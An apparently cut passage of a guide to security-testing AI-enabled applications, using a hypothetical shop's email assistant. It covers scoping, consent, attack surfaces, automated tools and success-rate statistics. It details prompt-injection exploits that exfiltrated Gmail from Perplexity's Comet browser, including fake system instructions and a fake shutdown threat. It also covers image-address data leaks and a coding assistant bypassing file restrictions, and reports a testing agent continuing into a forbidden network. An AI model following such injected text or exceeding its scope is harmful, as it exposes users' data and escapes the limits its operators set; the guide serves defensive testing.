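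With the source code, testers could see that the lookup function never checks who sent the email, even if every injection failed that week. They would still have to try the attacks, because the code doesn't show how the model responds to a particular email.

Logs help explain failed attacks because they show whether the injected instruction reached the model. The shop should therefore provide the full prompt, the tool calls and their results for every test email.

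The model itself usually remains a black box. The institute says that the client generally cannot give testers access to a commercial model's internal parameters, and that the provider's terms may limit the logs. Testers will also find it hard to check whether the training data contained personal information, since they do not know what was in it.

With inside access, testers hold more confidential material and may find attacks that depend on knowledge outsiders would struggle to get. The second problem is manageable if the testers note in each finding what they knew. A sensible compromise is for the shop to give them no inside information for the first two days and then give them everything it controls.

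### Live system or copy

The choice of environment can also hide faults. A test on the live system can slow it down for customers, and an application that learns from its users may learn from the attacks too. A staging environment, a separate copy for testing, avoids most of these problems, but the institute warns that results there may differ from those on the live system. The copy might have a different mail filter, for instance, or a service account with fewer permissions. The shop can do most of the testing on a copy and then repeat the serious attacks on the live system against planted orders.

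The institute also suggests asking staff to suspend some monitoring or suppress alerts during the test, because the attacks may trigger a very large number of alerts. This is sometimes necessary, but the institute recognises the risk that a real attack may happen during the test. It would usually be safer to leave the alerts on and mark those from the testers' known addresses.

### Who has to consent

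In many countries, attacking a computer system without permission is a crime, and the shop can give permission only for what it controls, namely its own code, data and accounts. Its signature doesn't cover the computers of the cloud host, the mail service or the model provider, although a single hostile email may pass through all three.

The Japanese institute tells red teams to comply with the terms of every third-party service and to ask providers for any logs they need. Where a licence limits the number of queries, the institute advises against flooding the service or sending single requests that use unusual amounts of computing power. It also rules out attacks that alter the provider's infrastructure, because other customers depend on it.

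Terms differ between providers and change over time, so the shop should read the current terms for its account and keep a dated copy. It needs to know whether it may send adversarial prompts through its application, whether it must give notice, which content remains forbidden during a test, and whether an outside firm may use its access. If the terms are unclear, it should get a written answer before the start date. Otherwise an automated abuse system could suspend the shop's account during the test and leave customers without replies. A provider's bug bounty is no substitute for this permission, since its rules concern the provider's own products.

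The cloud host and mail service need the same check. The shop should also tell the people who run any connected system, such as the warehouse software, what the test will involve, when it will run and what it might affect.

### Safeguards during the test

Test accounts and planted data prevent most accidents. The shop can invent customers with distinctive addresses and a few orders each. If one of those addresses appears in a reply to somebody else, it proves the leak without harming a real person. The shop also needs to restrict the sending function so that a manipulated assistant can email only the testers. Similarly, under OWASP's vendor criteria, firms should isolate destructive tool calls.

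Spending limits matter more than in a conventional test, because the shop pays for each call to the model. An attack that sends the agent into a loop could run up a large bill overnight. The shop should also record the exact model version and settings before the test starts. The provider may update the model during the test, so the testers should note any change.

Stop conditions need a named person who can stop the test. The *Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), an annex to the Japanese guide, recommends agreeing in advance how to respond to failures, disruption and critical vulnerabilities. Testers should report urgent flaws immediately rather than wait for the final report.

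If testers still come across real personal data, they should stop that line of attack, tell the shop, keep only the minimum evidence with names and addresses blacked out, and delete the rest by an agreed date. The contract should forbid them from pasting such data into outside AI tools.

### Laws, standards and contracts

An organisation may have to test an AI-enabled application under a rule that does not mention AI. As usd points out, AI systems in a company's infrastructure are subject to the same security regulations as the rest of its IT. The shop should therefore start by checking whether its existing obligations now cover the assistant.

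Rules written for AI are less settled. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, describes ISO/IEC 27090 as the global standard for AI security and the EU AI Act's security standard as a draft. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 weaknesses in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including the AI Act. A compliance team can use it to show which control a finding concerns, but a match does not mean the framework requires an external penetration test.

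A European reporting duty also began on 11 September 2026, though Constantin says it is not aimed at excessive agency. A reporting duty does not by itself oblige anyone to hire testers. The Japanese guide and OWASP's manual are advisory.

Contracts can require more than any of these. A large customer or an insurer may ask for an independent test every year, or after major changes. The shop should show the draft scope to whoever asked for the test, because a report that excludes the assistant's tools may not satisfy them.

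### A scope for the shop's assistant

The shop and its testers could put their agreement on one page:

| Item | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether someone who can only send email can obtain another customer's data or make the assistant break the shop's rules. |
| Dates | 11 to 22 January 2027. Engineers keep the next two weeks free for urgent repairs. |
| In scope | Mailbox, text extraction, system prompt, retrieved documents and messages, order lookup, sending function, service account and staff console. |
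| Out of scope | The providers' own infrastructure, the payment system, deception of staff, and attacks meant to overload a service. |
| Failures | The assistant discloses another customer's order, promises money, or emails anyone except the sender. An email runs code in the staff console. The assistant refuses an ordinary question about the sender's own order. |
| Harmful content | One tester spends a day writing as distressed customers. Nobody tests other harmful content. |
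| Access | No inside information for two days, then the system prompt, source code and full logs. |
| Environment | A copy with the live settings. On the last day, testers repeat serious attacks on the live system against planted orders only. |
| Test data | Twenty invented customers with unique addresses. During attacks, the assistant can send email only to the testers. |
| Model | The shop records the version and settings every morning. Testers pause if either changes. |
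| Spending | At most £2,000 in model charges, with a warning at £1,000. |
| Stop conditions | A real customer receives a test email, the live service slows down, or staff suspect a real attack. The head of engineering decides when to resume. |
| Personal data | Testers stop at the first real record, report it within an hour, black out the evidence and delete all copies by 26 February. |
| Urgent findings | Testers phone the head of engineering the same day. |
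| Permission | The shop's director signs. The shop attaches dated copies of the cloud, mail and model providers' terms, with any written consent those terms require. |

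## How testers work through the application

Once both sides have signed the scope, the testers work out how data moves through the application. They do this before emailing the assistant, because a strange reply is hard to interpret until they know what the model can read and do.

### Mapping the application

The US security company Trail of Bits (2025) calls its mapping method TRAIL. With the client's help, its engineers list every component in scope. They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control separates, or should separate, two components, and group components that share boundaries into trust zones. They then examine the connections between components, especially those that cross a boundary, and consider who could misuse each one. From this they produce threat scenarios, each describing how an attacker could exploit a single connection.

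The most useful boundaries to find are those without controls. At the shop, the model's requests reach the order database through a lookup function that never checks who made the request. Trail of Bits argues that an organisation that makes only one-off fixes keeps getting tickets for the same problem, and that threat modelling exposes the weak design behind them. The shop's testers might find twenty differently worded emails that leak an order, all because the lookup function lacks that one check.

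A map of the shop's assistant could look like this:

| Connection | What the application should do there |
|---|---|
| Incoming email to the model | Remove text that a human reader could not see |
| Earlier messages to the model | Retrieve only this sender's messages |
| Model to the order lookup | Confirm in code that the sender owns the order |
| Model to the sending function | Allow replies only to the sender |
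| Reply to the customer's mail program | Remove links and images that the shop did not create |
| Conversation to the staff console | Display the text without running any of it as code |

One email can affect every row. In the two days before the shop shares any inside information, the testers have to guess at much of the map. They correct it once they have the source code.

### Exposed services and identity

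SRLabs' *AI Security* describes how a German testing firm works through an application, leaving the model until last. The firm first looks for anything that outsiders can reach but should not, such as debug pages and administration panels. It then examines the assistant's identity, meaning the accounts and tokens the assistant uses and what an attacker could reach with them. Next, it tests the back end and other software around the model. Finally, it attacks the model, along with its tools and memory.

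SRLabs has found that the easiest way into the AI deployments it tests is usually an ordinary mistake, such as an account with too many privileges. It also notes that prompt injection needs three things to cause damage: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. All three conditions depend on how the organisation has built and configured the application. Testers who check them first can judge how much harm an injection could do before they get one to work.

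The firm's main example is in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx. They examined a large company's publicly reachable AI assistant and found its back end's address in a file that the web page loaded. The back end ran on Django, a web framework, with debug mode on, a setting that helps developers by showing the program's internal state after an error. One malformed request, sent without logging in, returned the system prompt and the administrator's username and password.

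The password opened an administration panel that had no second login step. Rehme and colleagues could read every conversation and uploaded file there, and could change how the assistant behaved. The panel also displayed working identity tokens for the company's Microsoft accounts. They used one to retrieve profile data from a directory of millions of employee accounts. They reached the directory without attacking the model, and the company fixed the problems after they reported them. The company had not requested the review, so the case doesn't show how a commissioned tester gets permission.

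Rehme and colleagues blame haste. Managers want a working assistant within weeks, and security work focuses on the model because it gets the most attention. AI-enabled applications also hold powerful credentials for legitimate reasons, since an assistant that searches documents and calendars needs access to both. One leaked set of credentials can therefore give access to far more than it would in a typical web application.

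Testers of this layer try addresses that the site does not link to, search the web page's files for keys, and cause errors on purpose to see what they reveal. *From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) describes a chatbot that the Polish firm SecuRing tested for a logistics company. Certain special characters in a message caused an error that disclosed internal settings and contact details. Nastaj then found other client identifiers in the site's code and repeated the request with one of them. This time the error contained a secret key for a Copilot service, because the application put the client's entire record into its error messages.

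A test of this layer succeeds when the testers obtain a working credential, open an interface meant only for staff, or show that the assistant's account can reach data it does not need. To identify unneeded access, SRLabs compares what an assistant needs with what its account allows. In its example, a support assistant needs only the user's own ticket and the public help articles, but its account can also read every ticket and the internal wiki, and can call the user-administration system. The shop's testers could report similar unneeded access as soon as they learned what the service account can read, even if no injection had worked yet.

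SRLabs warns that its published case is a single example and does not show how common such mistakes are. Still, the order makes sense because these checks are quick and a serious result affects everything after them. But attacks on the model need many repetitions, so a team that leaves them all to the last two days may run out of time. The shop's testers could run automated prompts overnight from the first day and examine the other layers by hand during working hours. They should also keep going after an early success, because they can't tell from a leaked administrator password whether an email can extract an order.

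### The web interface

Testers next examine the pages where customers and staff use the application. They log in as one user and request another user's records, and they check how the application protects sessions and whether it limits the number of requests. They succeed if they can read or change something that belongs to someone else.

cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), by another German testing firm, reports that organisations with advanced AI features consistently neglect basic web security. One common gap is a weak or missing content security policy, a list of the sources from which a browser may load images, scripts and other content for a page. Testers usually rate this as minor. It becomes more serious when a model writes part of the page, because an attacker who manipulates the model can make the browser contact the attacker's server.

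Missing limits also matter more when each request takes a lot of computation. Nastaj gave a chatbot a file containing a very large number of words that began with the same letter and asked it to extract them all. After 100 such requests, the whole application was unavailable for about ten minutes. The shop's scope excludes attacks meant to overload a service, so its testers would send only a few emails that take a lot of computation to process, note that nothing stopped them, and report the missing limit.

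### The model's handling of untrusted content

To look for prompt injection, testers plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a particular nonsense word, in every source the model reads. If the word appears in the reply, an attacker can influence the model through that source. The testers then try to cause one of the failures listed in the scope.

SRLabs pursues each attack until it causes a real action or disclosure, and does not treat odd output alone as a vulnerability. This is a good rule for security findings because it keeps harmless replies from filling the report. It does not suit the day that one of the shop's testers spends writing as distressed customers, when a cruel reply is itself the failure. SRLabs turns down work that is mainly about content safety.

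Prompt injection is possible because a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, but developers often make the problem worse by overlooking a source of untrusted text. Nastaj tested a bank's application in which users could create their own assistants by filling in a name, a description and instructions. The assistant refused malicious instructions in the instructions field but followed similar ones in the name field, because the application inserted the name into the system prompt, which had more authority than the part of the prompt containing the user's instructions. A tester who tried only the instructions field would have missed the vulnerability.

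Pictures are another source that developers overlook. In the refund case from Kroll, the hostile text was on an invoice image. cirosec describes research in which the browser company Brave hid faint blue text on a yellow background. People could barely see the text, but an AI assistant given a screenshot of the page read it and treated it as commands.

Internal documents can carry injections too. In some of its tests, cirosec hid instructions in clients' SharePoint files and document databases, and the assistant then gave malicious answers to users who asked ordinary questions. Some applications also save facts about a user for later conversations. An injection saved in this memory can leak data from every new conversation until someone deletes it.

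Many applications put a filter in front of the model to block text that looks like an attack. Kroll tested one such application, an online pharmacy's assistant that answered questions about medicines and cited the relevant fact sheets. The testers got past the filter and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. This could harm users, particularly because they have good reason to trust an assistant that normally cites its sources.

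Another defence is to have a smaller, hardened model summarise outside web pages before the main model sees them. ChatGPT and Claude now do this, according to cirosec. It makes injection harder but does not rule it out, because the injected instructions may still end up in the summary.

### The Comet engagement

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant in a side panel that can read the current page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes a test that Perplexity commissioned before launch, in April 2025.

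The testers divided Comet into two trust zones. One was the user's own computer, with its browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history moved data between the two zones. This suggested an attack in which a hostile web page could make the assistant use those tools on a site where the user was already logged in.

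The testers chose Gmail as that site. In each exploit, the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's emails to the attacker's server. The testers used four techniques, often in combination:

- **Summarisation instructions.** The page explained how to summarise it, and the assistant often followed the explanation.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presented the attacker's instructions as a security check.
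- **Fake system instructions.** Text on the page imitated the format of instructions from the assistant's builder.
- **Fake user requests.** Text on the page imitated a message from the user.

One exploit used a fake anti-abuse check. The attackers' page contained instructions for the assistant to visit a second page and copy its text for verification, but the second page redirected to Gmail. The instructions also included a promise that nobody would keep the data and a threat of a 24-hour lockout if the assistant did not comply.

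Another exploit divided an article into three parts that the assistant had to collect and join. The first part redirected to Gmail, so the web address that the assistant visited to join the parts included the emails. A third exploit used a false security policy that required the assistant to have pages validated before summarising them. The attacker's server received the emails and reported that the content was safe, with 98% confidence.

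The most elaborate exploit had two stages. A fake message, written as if it came from the user, told the assistant that the first page was the wrong one, sent it to a second page, and gave it permission to share personal information with that site. The second page then relied on this permission to ask for the emails.

The last exploit was a variant of the three-part article. The testers added a false system warning that the assistant might be shut down if it performed badly. Their first version worked, although it contained three accidental misspellings. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the errors, but did not explain why or say how often it tried each version. Because a model's replies vary, the result could be misleading if the testers tried each version only a few times.

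Testers should keep the exact text of every attack, including any mistakes, because the attack may no longer work if an engineer tidies it up. They should also try several wordings before deciding that a defence holds.

In all five exploits, a stranger's page led the assistant into a logged-in mailbox. A rule in the browser's code against that step would probably have stopped them all, whatever the page said. Trail of Bits recommends mapping trust boundaries before launch, keeping outside content separate from instructions, testing regularly for injection, giving the assistant only the permissions it needs, and applying the usual controls on untrusted input. Limiting permissions is probably the most dependable of these, because it still helps when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Perplexity has since published an account of its defences.

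### Tool calls and their permissions

A prompt injection does more damage if the model can call tools. Testers try to make the assistant call a tool that the task does not need, or call the right tool with the wrong details, such as another customer's order number. The attack succeeds if the logs show that the call ran and returned or changed something the attacker was not authorized to see or change. If the model requests the wrong order but the lookup function rejects the request, the application has blocked the attack, but the testers should still record that the model made the request.

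David C of the NCSC advises developers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. The shop's testers can therefore leave out the model and call the order lookup directly through the assistant's account. If it returns any order they ask for, the account's permissions are too wide, and the testers need the model only to show that an email can exploit those permissions.

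David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an email from a stranger should never make the assistant retrieve anything that the stranger could not obtain directly.

cirosec explains why applications so often break this rule. Passing each user's own credentials through to every tool is complicated, so developers give the back end one general account with far too much access and add no check on the individual user. The shop's service account is an example.

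Restricting one tool may not be enough if another can reach the same data. cirosec describes an attack that researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's code editor. They hid instructions in tiny type in an online programming guide, and these instructions made the editor's assistant collect passwords and send them out through a web address. The settings should have kept the assistant away from sensitive files, but it read them with terminal commands instead of its restricted file reader.

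SRLabs considers two further tests important for applications with tools and memory. The first compares the tool description given to the model with what the tool does, since a malicious tool can return correct results while secretly forwarding data. The second checks whether text written in one session can influence an action in a later one. At the shop, a tester could place an instruction in an email and ask an innocent question a week later, when the application retrieves that email.

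### The display of output

The last layer is the part of the application that displays the model's text to a person. Many applications let the model format its replies in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images, which the application converts into HTML. Testers ask the model for a harmless image, a link and a small piece of script, and check how the browser handles each one. They succeed if the browser sends planted data to a server they control, or if their script runs in another person's browser. A script that runs only in the tester's own browser is harmless unless the tester finds a way to deliver it to other users.

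The weakness arises because developers treat the model's output as their own trusted text, even though an attacker may have shaped it. In one test, cirosec made an assistant add an image to its reply and put customers' email addresses into the image's web address. When the browser tried to load the image, which the content security policy allowed, it sent the addresses to the testers' server. Kroll found a similar fault in its health insurance case, where the application's personalised guidance could contain malicious code capable of stealing health data.

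cirosec prefers to read the source code of the component that converts Markdown, because some versions can also produce buttons, forms and custom elements. Testers who only send a standard batch of attacks may never try these.

Sometimes the dangerous text comes from a web page the chatbot cites rather than from the model. Nastaj tested a chatbot that searched the internet and listed its sources under each answer. The application displayed the sources' titles and descriptions without sanitizing them, so a script in a title ran in the user's browser. Nastaj put such a script in a profile page on SecuRing's own website, asked a question that led the chatbot to that page, and showed that an attacker could take over the account of anyone who asked the same question.

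A second case from Nastaj closely resembles the shop's staff console. In a logistics company's support chat, a script in a customer's message ran only in that customer's browser, which seemed harmless. When an administrator opened the conversation in a separate application, the script ran there too, so an anonymous customer could steal the administrator's session. Nastaj found this only because the test included both applications.

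### The Quarkslab engagement

The French security company Quarkslab combined flaws from several of these layers in a red team exercise against a client's live system. To protect the client, the company recreated the flaws in an invented medical assistant that answers questions about patients' records for its account of the exercise, published in June 2026.

The testers started by running a ready-made set of prompts through Spikee, an automated testing tool. The application did not limit the number of prompts, so they could send many. They noticed from the replies that the application displayed images the model included. An attacker could therefore have written a prompt that sent a summary of medical data to an outside server through an image address. The victim would still have had to submit the prompt, perhaps after being tricked into it.

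The testers looked for a more serious flaw and found that the model would also repeat web code containing a script. The application ran the script and had no adequate content security policy to block it. So far, the script ran only in the attacker's own conversation.

The next weakness was in the session cookie, which identifies the logged-in user to the server. It lacked the HttpOnly flag, which prevents scripts from reading a cookie, and two other flags that restrict when the browser sends it. The attacker's script could therefore read a session cookie, but still only the attacker's own.

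A missing ownership check completed the attack chain. The application had no button for sharing a conversation, but each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person requesting it owned it. An attacker could plant the script in a conversation and send the link to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the script would run and send the administrator's cookie to the attacker, who could use it to log in and control the whole platform.

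Quarkslab considers the way output is displayed the most important thing to fix. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and making all its text safe before display, then adding a strict content security policy and ownership checks. Any one of these fixes would have broken this attack chain, but the client should make them all, because the missing ownership check exposed private medical conversations even without a script. HttpOnly would have stopped the script from reading the cookie, but the script could still have acted inside the administrator's open session.

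Any web tester would recognize three of the four weaknesses, and the fourth is an old fault in which the hostile text comes from a new source. If the client had bought a test of the model alone, the testers might have reported that the model repeats code when asked, which a reader could reasonably have rated as trivial.

### Automated prompt-testing tools

Testers use tools to send hundreds of prompts in bulk and assess the replies, rather than typing each prompt by hand. Capitella's *Spikee* demonstrates the tool of the same name, which Quarkslab used, on an invented webmail service whose model summarises a user's inbox. The tool builds test cases by combining ordinary documents, the instruction an attacker wants to inject, and various ways of disguising it. Each malicious email was designed to make the summary leak a password reset code through an image address, and 19 of the 60 emails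 succeeded.

Capitella recommends a targeted set like this over thousands of general attacks, which are slow and expensive and may have little to do with the application. The shop's testers could combine ordinary delivery questions with an instruction to reveal a planted order, and have Spikee search every reply for that order's unique address. They would first have to write a short program connecting Spikee to the mailbox. According to Reversec's current documentation for Spikee, *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, most engagements start with such a connector.

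garak is broader. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, which look for problems from data leaks to toxic language, and detectors that decide whether each reply is a failure. By default it collects five replies to every prompt. It can test a bare model or a full application, and suits a first sweep for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

PyRIT is a toolkit testers use to build their own attacks. Microsoft, its developer, describes components that supply prompts, convert them into other forms such as Word documents or text on images, send them, and score the results. PyRIT can run multi-turn conversations. It can also place a hostile document in a storage account for another system to read later, which makes it suitable for testing indirect injection.

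Judging replies is a weak point in all such tools. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined 25 of garak's attack categories on three models. They tested different evaluators, the components that decide whether an attack succeeded, on the same attacks and replies. Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, disagreed with a language model on more than 5% of the replies in 22 categories and on more than half in six.

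Erez and colleagues replaced evaluators where necessary, which raised the accuracy of the judgements from 72% to 89%, measured against a third model. They estimate that reported success rates can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. The study used an older version of garak, and some of the disagreement may reflect different definitions of success rather than mistakes. The shop still has good reason to reject a report that consists of a scanner's scores. Searching replies for a planted address is much more reliable because the address is either there or not, but it can miss a leak if the model rewrites the address.

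A low success rate is also weak evidence of safety. When Capitella wrote the guide, Spikee did not adapt its attacks to the application's replies, whereas a determined attacker would. Reversec has since added attacks that change during a test and others that develop over several turns. These make the tool more like a determined attacker, but it can still try only the approaches that someone has programmed or that its own model generates.

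A tool that reads only replies also misses effects outside them. The shop's assistant could look up the wrong order without mentioning it in the reply, or a script could run in the staff console hours later. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests behaviour that passes through a model and was not designed to run or control real autonomous agents. In the Quarkslab test, Spikee produced the replies that caught the testers' attention, but the cookie and the missing ownership check were unrelated to prompts.

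Testers can also hand the repetitive work to a language model. The security company Praetorian did this when it tested a desktop assistant that used Claude to operate an asset-management platform. The testers wrote a script that could send messages to the assistant, then gave the script to another copy of Claude with instructions on how to test. The client's strict prompts and coded safeguards withstood this probing, but the testers reached their goal another way.

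### Testers who use language models

Language models now help with most other parts of a penetration test. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. About 95% had used language models for testing in the previous year. Even if a model could do all the technical work alone, 85% said they would want a person involved, most often to control risk and keep the test within its limits.

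Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 40 participants. They paired participants by experience and randomly assigned one of each pair to use a coding agent, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. The other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a computer network. The network was conventional, so the results may not carry over to AI-enabled applications.

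| Result | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| People who tested something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 |

The gains from using a model are large, but the best individual performer worked without one. Testers without a model also made 16 findings that no model user made, including one critical one, possibly because using the model led people to take similar routes. Of the 13 model users who got into the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without a model got in through a network gateway, which no model user managed to exploit.

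The same agent working alone produced 22 valid findings but never reached the internal network. It spent its time on one outer system. A human participant whose agent had stalled on that system told the agent to try another, and got further. A buyer who judges a test by the number of findings would have been pleased with the lone agent's report but learned nothing from it about the internal network.

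Participants with a model submitted 411 candidate findings for the experts to check, compared with 139 from those without one. The rejection rates differed less, at about a quarter with a model and roughly a fifth without. Some reports named the wrong machine, and one described a suspected password flaw as a full account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account.

Out-of-scope testing is the most worrying result for a client. Four people took 87% of the out-of-scope actions, but most of the other participants who had a model also went out of scope at least once. In one case, a participant selected the agent's suggestion to test a forbidden network. The agent treated the selection as permission and continued even after identifying that the network was not on the original list.

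Yu and colleagues conclude that written instructions and human supervision are not enough, and recommend technical limits on what the agent can reach. For the shop, this would mean letting the testers' machines connect only to the systems named in the scope, so that an agent could not reach the payment system or the providers' own infrastructure even if it tried. The shop could also ask for a few days of manual testing, since a team that relies on one model may keep finding the same way in.

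## Measuring an attack that succeeds only some of the time

Suppose the shop's testers send the email with the hidden note about merged parcels 50 times, and four of the replies disclose another customer's order. The first leak is enough to prove the weakness exists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof". But a single leak doesn't show whether the email works half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

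A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one. At an 8% success rate, an engineer who sends the email ten times has a 43% chance of seeing no leak. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the engineer needs to send it 36 times.

### What to count and what to hold fixed

For the shop's email, the attack success rate is 4/50, or 8%. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times, each time with no earlier conversation, and calculating a separate rate for each attack. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a rate applies to one session and that a later session may not reproduce it.

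Testers can limit that problem by keeping the conditions of every attempt the same. All 50 attempts should use the same model version, system prompt, settings, retrieved documents and tool permissions, and these should match the live application. OWASP's *AI security testing* adds that attacks should go through the application's own interface rather than straight to the model, so that the application's filters can stop them.

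Details that look minor can change the success rate. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran 460 trials on agents built on two older models. The position of the hostile text in the agent's series of tool calls mattered most. At the shop, the mailbox history is the most likely source of trouble, because the application retrieves a customer's earlier messages. By the tenth attempt from one address, the model could be reading nine previous copies of the attack, so the testers should clear the history between attempts.

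Testers also need to define success before they start. For example, an attempt could count as successful if the email that reaches the tester contains the full planted address for order 48190. "The assistant leaked an order" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a reply that names the town but not the street counts. Testers can reasonably exclude attempts that time out, provided they report how many they excluded.

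Each harmful effect needs its own success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical blog from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example with five injected tasks. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, which hid large differences in how often each task succeeded and how much damage it would do.

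Published success rates can also have different denominators. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers usually report the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded. In one study they criticise, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method chose the most promising of 392 replies for each goal, while the older one had a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

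The same results can look reassuring or alarming depending on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, but every model failed at least once.

### How precise the rate is

Fifty attempts are a small sample. If the testers sent the same email another 50 times, they might see two leaks or seven. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a small number of successes, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

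(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

Here x is the number of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Four successes in 50 attempts give an interval of about 3% to 19%. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 0.5% to 15.5%. It works badly when successes are rare. If no attempts succeed, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the testers had proved the attack impossible.

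*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) publishes Wilson intervals beside its attack success rates. One rate is 2.47%, with an interval of 1.79% to 3.38%. An interval that narrow takes about 1,500 attempts. The shop does not need that much precision, since it would have to fix the leak whether the rate was 3% or 19%. It should still report the interval, or somebody will read a later result of 6% as an improvement.

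### What an attacker gains by trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 8% per attempt, an attacker who sends the shop 20 emails succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%. Across the Wilson interval for the per-attempt rate, this probability ranges from about 47% to about 98%.

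A success rate per attempt is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many attempts an attacker could make. An attack that needs a new verified bank account each time is harder to repeat than one that needs only a mailbox.

### What a clean run means

Testers often want to know what they can conclude if an attack never works. The usual method is to find the true rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of:

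1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. The last column of the table applies the repeated-attempts formula to the bound.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 18% |

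If the attack fails 50 times in a row, it could still work as often as about one time in 17. The shop needs about 299 failures in a row to bring that upper estimate below 1%. If each attempt costs 5p in model charges, that is about £15, so the £2,000 limit in the scope is enough to test every serious attack this way.

A measured success rate of zero is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of a larger set, the average success rate across that set could still be as high as 2.3%. In a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The two results are compatible, but the tests differ too much for one to confirm the other.

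### When attempts are not alike

The repeated-attempts formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next. Neither is quite true of a real application. For instance, the shop's mail service might block a sender after several odd messages, making later attempts less likely to work.

A less obvious problem arises when the rate is an average over different cases. Suppose the testers spread their 50 emails evenly over five planted orders, and all four leaks involved the one order sent as a gift. The email might then work 40% of the time on gift orders and never on others. After 20 tries on each order, an attacker would have only the gift orders, a fifth of the total, whereas the formula applied to the 8% average predicts 81%. When rates vary between cases, applying the formula to their average gives an upper limit on the share of cases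 an attacker can expect to succeed on.

In real tests, repeating an attack raised the success rate, but by less than it would have if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With independent attempts that each had a 57% chance, it would have been practically 100%. VentureBeat reports a similar gap in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Equal, independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment no attack worked in 200 attempts.

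Two applications with the same average attack success rate can also differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models, repeating each request 49 times under various settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the replies more random. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

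The shop's testers should therefore record which order each attempt targeted, and report the rate for each order separately if the rates differ. They could also measure the effect of persistence directly by making 20 attempts on each of several orders and counting how many orders leaked.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

So far the attacker has sent the same email every time. A real attacker whose email fails will rewrite it, and small changes can matter, as with the Comet exploit that stopped working once the testers corrected its typing errors. Replaying a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to that list, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise each attempt based on the result of the previous one.

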